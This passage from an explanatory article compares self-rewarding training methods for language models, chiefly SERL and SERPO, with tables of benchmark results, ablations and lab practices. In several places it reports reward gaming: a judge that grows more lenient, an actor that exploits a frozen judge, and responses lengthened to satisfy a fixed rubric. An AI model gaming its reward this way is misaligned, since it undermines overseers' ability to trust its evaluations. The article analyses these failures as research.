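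SERL does remove position bias, a preference for whichever response comes first or second. The judge compares each pair of responses twice in each order. If it always picked the second response, half of its judgements on every pair would cancel the other half, and its average reward would be zero. If the order were fixed, always picking the second response would produce a perfectly consistent ranking and receive the full reward. When the researchers stopped swapping the order, the judge developed a preference for the second response.

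### Results with Qwen3-8B

For general questions, Ou and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B on 5,000 prompts and tested it on AlpacaEval 2.0. The table gives length-controlled win rates in percent.

| | Win rate |
|---|---|
| Before training | 52.37 |
| Self-rewarding | 51.29 |
| Certainty-based reward | 52.11 |
| Meta-Rewarding | 54.73 |
| SERL without rewards for judgements | 54.50 |
| SERL without swapping the order | 54.01 |
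| SERL | 59.90 |
| Qwen3-32B, a larger model | 62.16 |

SERL gained 7.5 points, but only about 2 without rewards for judgements, so training the judge seems to account for most of the improvement. Responses shortened from 3,100 to 3,017 characters, so extra length does not explain the gain. The comparison with self-rewarding and Meta-Rewarding is less informative because the researchers skipped the fine-tuning on human data that both methods normally start with, in order to keep out human labels.

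GPT-4o rated SERL's summary better than the original model's for 120 of 300 news articles and worse for 43, with 137 ties. On 300 story prompts, it rated SERL's story better for 78 and worse for 9, with 213 ties. SERL's summaries were 12% longer than the original model's, and its stories were 21% longer.

The results of these tests depend heavily on the grader. With GPT-4o as the grader, SERL won 295 comparisons and tied five against a model trained on human reference summaries with ROUGE-L as its reward. That model's summaries were about a fifth as long as SERL's. ROUGE-L, which Jiang and colleagues used to evaluate semantic voting, might well have ranked the two models the other way round. The published results therefore don't show whether SERL or semantic voting writes better summaries.

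The graders in these tests also followed much the same instructions as the judge in training. The researchers adapted the judge's prompt for general questions from AlpacaEval's grading prompt. For summaries, both the judge and GPT-4o assessed factuality, conciseness, objectivity and helpfulness. GPT-4 Turbo gave similar verdicts to GPT-4o, but both come from the same company and may favour the same kinds of answers. SERL clearly improved by the standard it was trained on, but human readers would be a more independent test.

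The gain was smaller with Qwen3-1.7B, from 31.61% to 34.40%. The published training curves cover only 48 steps, too few to show whether SERL would eventually collapse as majority voting does.

### The case against consensus

*SERPO* raises two objections to rewarding agreement on open-ended questions. The responses may all leave out the same important point, and a valid response may receive a low reward because it is unusual.

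One of its examples is a question from a woman in her third trimester who has persistent headaches. They could be tension headaches or a sign of preeclampsia, a dangerous condition that involves high blood pressure. If seven of eight responses recommend rest and plenty of water, and one tells her to have her blood pressure and urine checked the same day, a vote would reward the seven for agreeing on incomplete advice. Semantic voting would probably leave the eighth response out of the largest cluster or, if it stayed in, use it as the dispreferred response.

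### Criteria that the model writes for itself

SERPO begins with three copies of the same model. One is the *actor*, which answers the questions and changes during training. The other two stay frozen: a rubric writer and a judge. Like TTRL, the method trains on the test questions without their answers. Each time a question comes up, the loop runs as follows:

1. The actor writes eight responses.
2. The judge checks each response against each criterion. It has to point to evidence in the response before it answers true or false.
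3. The program saves one good, one normal and one bad response in an archive that covers the last three visits to the question.
4. On every third visit, the rubric writer reads the archive and proposes up to five new criteria to explain why some responses are better.
5. The program weights the criteria by how well they separate the archived responses and removes those that repeatedly fail to do so.
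6. GRPO trains the actor on the weighted scores.

At the start there is no archive, so the rubric writer produces about five criteria from the question alone. Some describe what a good response must include, and others describe harmful mistakes.

The judge's score for a criterion is a probability, not a plain verdict:

$$q = \frac{e^{\ell_T}}{e^{\ell_T}+e^{\ell_F}}$$

Here $\ell_T$ and $\ell_F$ are the log-probabilities that the judge gives to the tokens "true" and "false". If the judge gives "true" a probability of 0.6 and "false" 0.2, then $q$ is 0.75. For a criterion that describes a mistake, the score is $1-q$. Two responses with pass probabilities of 0.95 and 0.55 would tie if only the verdict counted, so GRPO could not learn from the difference.

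The program fills the archive with the three responses whose total scores are furthest apart, chosen by maximising the product of the three gaps between the scores. These are always the responses with the highest score, the lowest score, and the score closest to halfway between them.

The usefulness of a criterion is

$$d = 4\,\mathrm{Var}(z)\,\max\!\left(0,\;\frac{C-D}{P}\right)$$

where $z$ stands for its scores on the archived responses. $P$ is the number of pairs of responses from different grades, such as a good one and a bad one. $C$ counts the pairs in which the response with the higher grade also scores higher on this criterion, and $D$ counts the pairs in which it scores lower.

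Suppose the archive for the headache question holds three responses of each grade. If all nine advise her to contact a doctor, a criterion requiring this advice has no variance, so $d = 0$. If only the three good ones tell her to do so the same day, a criterion requiring urgency has a variance of 2/9 and puts 18 of the 27 pairs in the right order. Its usefulness is about 0.59. The program deletes a criterion that falls in the weakest quarter for three rounds in a row.

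In *Rubrics as Rewards* (2025), an earlier method, the model that writes the criteria also assigns their weights, from 5 for essential facts down to −2 for common mistakes. SERPO instead calculates the weights from $d$, so if every response meets a criterion, its weight soon falls close to zero.

This only partly solves the problem of shared omissions, because SERPO can make rare advice more common but cannot reward advice that no response contains. If all eight responses leave out the blood pressure check, scores on a criterion requiring it will have almost no variance, so the criterion gives the actor nothing to learn from and the program may delete it.

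The grades in the archive also come from the existing criteria. A new criterion gets a substantial weight only if it ranks the responses in roughly the same order as the old ones, and even a correct criterion would have $d = 0$ if it reversed this order. SERPO therefore still relies on a kind of agreement, though between criteria instead of responses.

### Two votes as baselines

The SERPO paper compares its method with two kinds of vote, giving each 16 responses per question. The *response vote* uses a frozen copy of the model to summarise what each response mainly recommends, then rewards the largest group of responses whose summaries share at least half of their combined words.

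In *claim consensus*, the frozen copy splits each response into up to 12 separate claims and checks which responses support each claim. Claims supported by at least half of the responses form the consensus, and a response's reward is the share of consensus claims it supports. Claims outside the consensus don't affect the reward.

HealthBench questions call for medical advice, and ResearchQA questions are about scientific research. GPT-5.1 graded the answers against each benchmark's official rubrics, which SERPO did not use in training. The last row of the table comes from a run that did use these rubrics in training, with a larger model, Qwen3.6-27B, as the judge.

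| | HealthBench, Qwen3-4B | ResearchQA, Qwen3-4B | HealthBench, Qwen3.5-9B | ResearchQA, Qwen3.5-9B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 32.30 | 57.29 | 44.68 | 68.62 |
| Response vote | 34.27 | 57.91 | 53.75 | 67.43 |
| Claim consensus | 43.71 | 69.39 | 60.88 | 79.45 |
| SERPO | 49.83 | 77.60 | 65.31 | 83.18 |
| Larger judge, official rubrics | 56.14 | 82.73 | 68.41 | 90.21 |

SERPO gained between 14.6 and 20.6 points and beat claim consensus by 3.7 to 8.2 points, which supports the argument that agreement misses something. But claim consensus achieved 60% to 79% of SERPO's gains, so most of the improvement did not require a rubric. On these questions, the claims most responses shared were usually worth reinforcing.

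The response vote matches words, so its weak results are weaker evidence about voting by meaning. "See a doctor today" and "Seek medical care immediately" share no words, so the method would count them as different recommendations. The researchers believe their two baselines are the first voting rewards for open-ended test-time training, but semantic voting had already been used to train models on unlabelled test texts. Neither semantic voting nor EMPO is among the baselines.

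Longer responses do not explain SERPO's lead. During training, Qwen3-4B's responses grew by 79% to 120% with the two voting methods and by about 36% with SERPO. In a longer run on HealthBench, SERPO was still improving after 45 passes through the questions. Majority voting collapsed in fewer passes on a similar number of maths problems, although the tasks are too different for a close comparison.

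SERPO needs much more computation than an embedding model would. The judge checks eight responses against up to 15 criteria, which means up to 120 judgements each time a question comes up. A standard run with the 4-billion-parameter model took about 80 hours of computing on an H100, a powerful Nvidia chip.

### Which parts of SERPO matter

The researchers removed or changed one part of the method at a time, using Qwen3-4B on HealthBench. Length is measured relative to the original model's responses and averaged over three benchmarks.

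| | Score | Length |
|---|---|---|
| Full SERPO | 49.83 | 1.38 |
| True-or-false verdicts, no probabilities | 46.73 | 1.44 |
| Archive stops changing | 43.98 | 1.55 |
| Rubric writer also trains | 43.82 | 1.94 |
| Criteria stop changing | 43.54 | 2.29 |
| Judge also trains | 43.22 | 1.76 |
| Actor does not train | 32.06 | 1.31 |

When the criteria never changed, responses became more than twice as long and still scored lower. The actor may have learned to satisfy the fixed list by adding text, which would be harder if the list kept changing.

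The last row shows that the criteria do not help much as instructions. In that run, the model used its rubric as guidance while answering but did not train, and its score stayed about the same.

Training the judge helped SERL but hurt SERPO. However, the two experiments used different baselines. SERL uses one model to write and judge, so even without rewards for judgements, its judge changes as the model learns to write. SERPO's baseline was a frozen judge. A frozen judge might work better for SERL than training with or without those rewards, but Ou and colleagues did not try one.

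### Blind spots that a frozen judge keeps

Freezing the judge prevents it from becoming more lenient during training, as the judge did in the Meta-Rewarding experiments. But the actor can still learn to exploit a frozen judge, as happened in the Countdown experiments.

SERPO reduces this risk by giving the judge smaller questions. The judge needs medical knowledge to decide whether a response is good medical advice, but mostly needs to read carefully to decide whether it mentions a blood pressure check. The rubric writer has to supply the medical knowledge, and it has the same gaps as the actor at the start of training. Suppose the original model wrongly treats ibuprofen as a good choice for a headache in late pregnancy, when doctors advise against it. The actor may recommend it, the rubric may require "suitable pain relief", and the judge may accept ibuprofen as suitable. The researchers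 acknowledge that the rubric writer and judge may inherit the original model's biases.

The run with the larger judge and official rubrics scored 3 to 7 points higher than SERPO on the questions used for training, which gives a rough idea of how much SERPO loses by judging itself with its own criteria. Some of this advantage must come from training on the same rubrics that GPT-5.1 later used for grading. On four other benchmarks, SERPO was slightly ahead with both models, so self-written criteria do not seem to have made its learning less general.

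### Does the hidden grader share the judge's tastes?

SERPO's evaluation is more independent than SERL's. Its grader, GPT-5.1, comes from a different developer than the Qwen models, was not used in training, and graded against rubrics that the actor's rewards did not use. A preference peculiar to Qwen would not raise the score unless GPT-5.1 or the official rubrics also favoured it.

In both training and testing, a language model still checks responses against a list, so a model that learns to cover more items will tend to do well on any such list, whether or not a patient would find the answer clearer. The researchers labelled no answers, but they supplied some of the standard by writing separate instructions for the rubric writer on each benchmark. For ResearchQA, they told it to look for citations of key papers when a question requires them.

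Two of the other benchmarks have answer keys, so their scores don't depend on a grader's judgement. After training on HealthBench, the models gained 0.9 and 1.5 points on MedQA, a set of medical exam questions. After training on ResearchQA, they gained 6.1 and 2.0 points on GPQA-Diamond, a subset of GPQA. These gains are much smaller than those on the training questions, but multiple-choice tests measure knowledge more than the quality of advice. The results are better evidence that training did no harm than that the advice improved by 15 or 20 points. To confirm that improvement, doctors would have to compare the answers without knowing which model wrote them.

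### What laboratories say they use

Technical reports from two Chinese AI companies, DeepSeek and Moonshot AI, describe using self-judging to train large models. For general tasks that a program cannot check, the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) describes voting over the model's own evaluations, guided by written principles. As in SERL, the vote is over judgements rather than responses. DeepSeek reports a significant improvement in subjective evaluations.

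Moonshot's *Kimi K2 Technical Report* (2025) describes a method closer to a combination of SERL and SERPO. For tasks such as creative writing, the model ranks its own responses by comparing them in pairs against several rubrics. Some rubrics express the company's general values, some are meant to stop the model from exploiting the reward, and people write others for particular kinds of instruction. Moonshot first trains the judge on preference data, then keeps updating it during reinforcement learning with responses to tasks that have checkable answers. Part of the judge's training therefore depends on evidence from outside the model, whereas SERL's consistency reward does not.

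The *Kimi K2.5 Technical Report* (2026) extends model-based grading from conversation to agents that write code, search the web or produce documents. The grading uses several alternative rubrics so that the model cannot adapt to the weaknesses of just one.

*DeepSeek-V4* (2026) reports that DeepSeek no longer uses separate reward models that output a single score. For tasks that are hard to verify, the model in training grades its own responses using rubrics, and reinforcement learning improves its grading along with its writing. DeepSeek uses this method to train specialist models, from which the final model learns. The company says it needs only a small and varied set of human annotations, because the model can apply its own reasoning to new tasks. That is far less labelling than a conventional reward model requires, but still more than SERL or SERPO uses.
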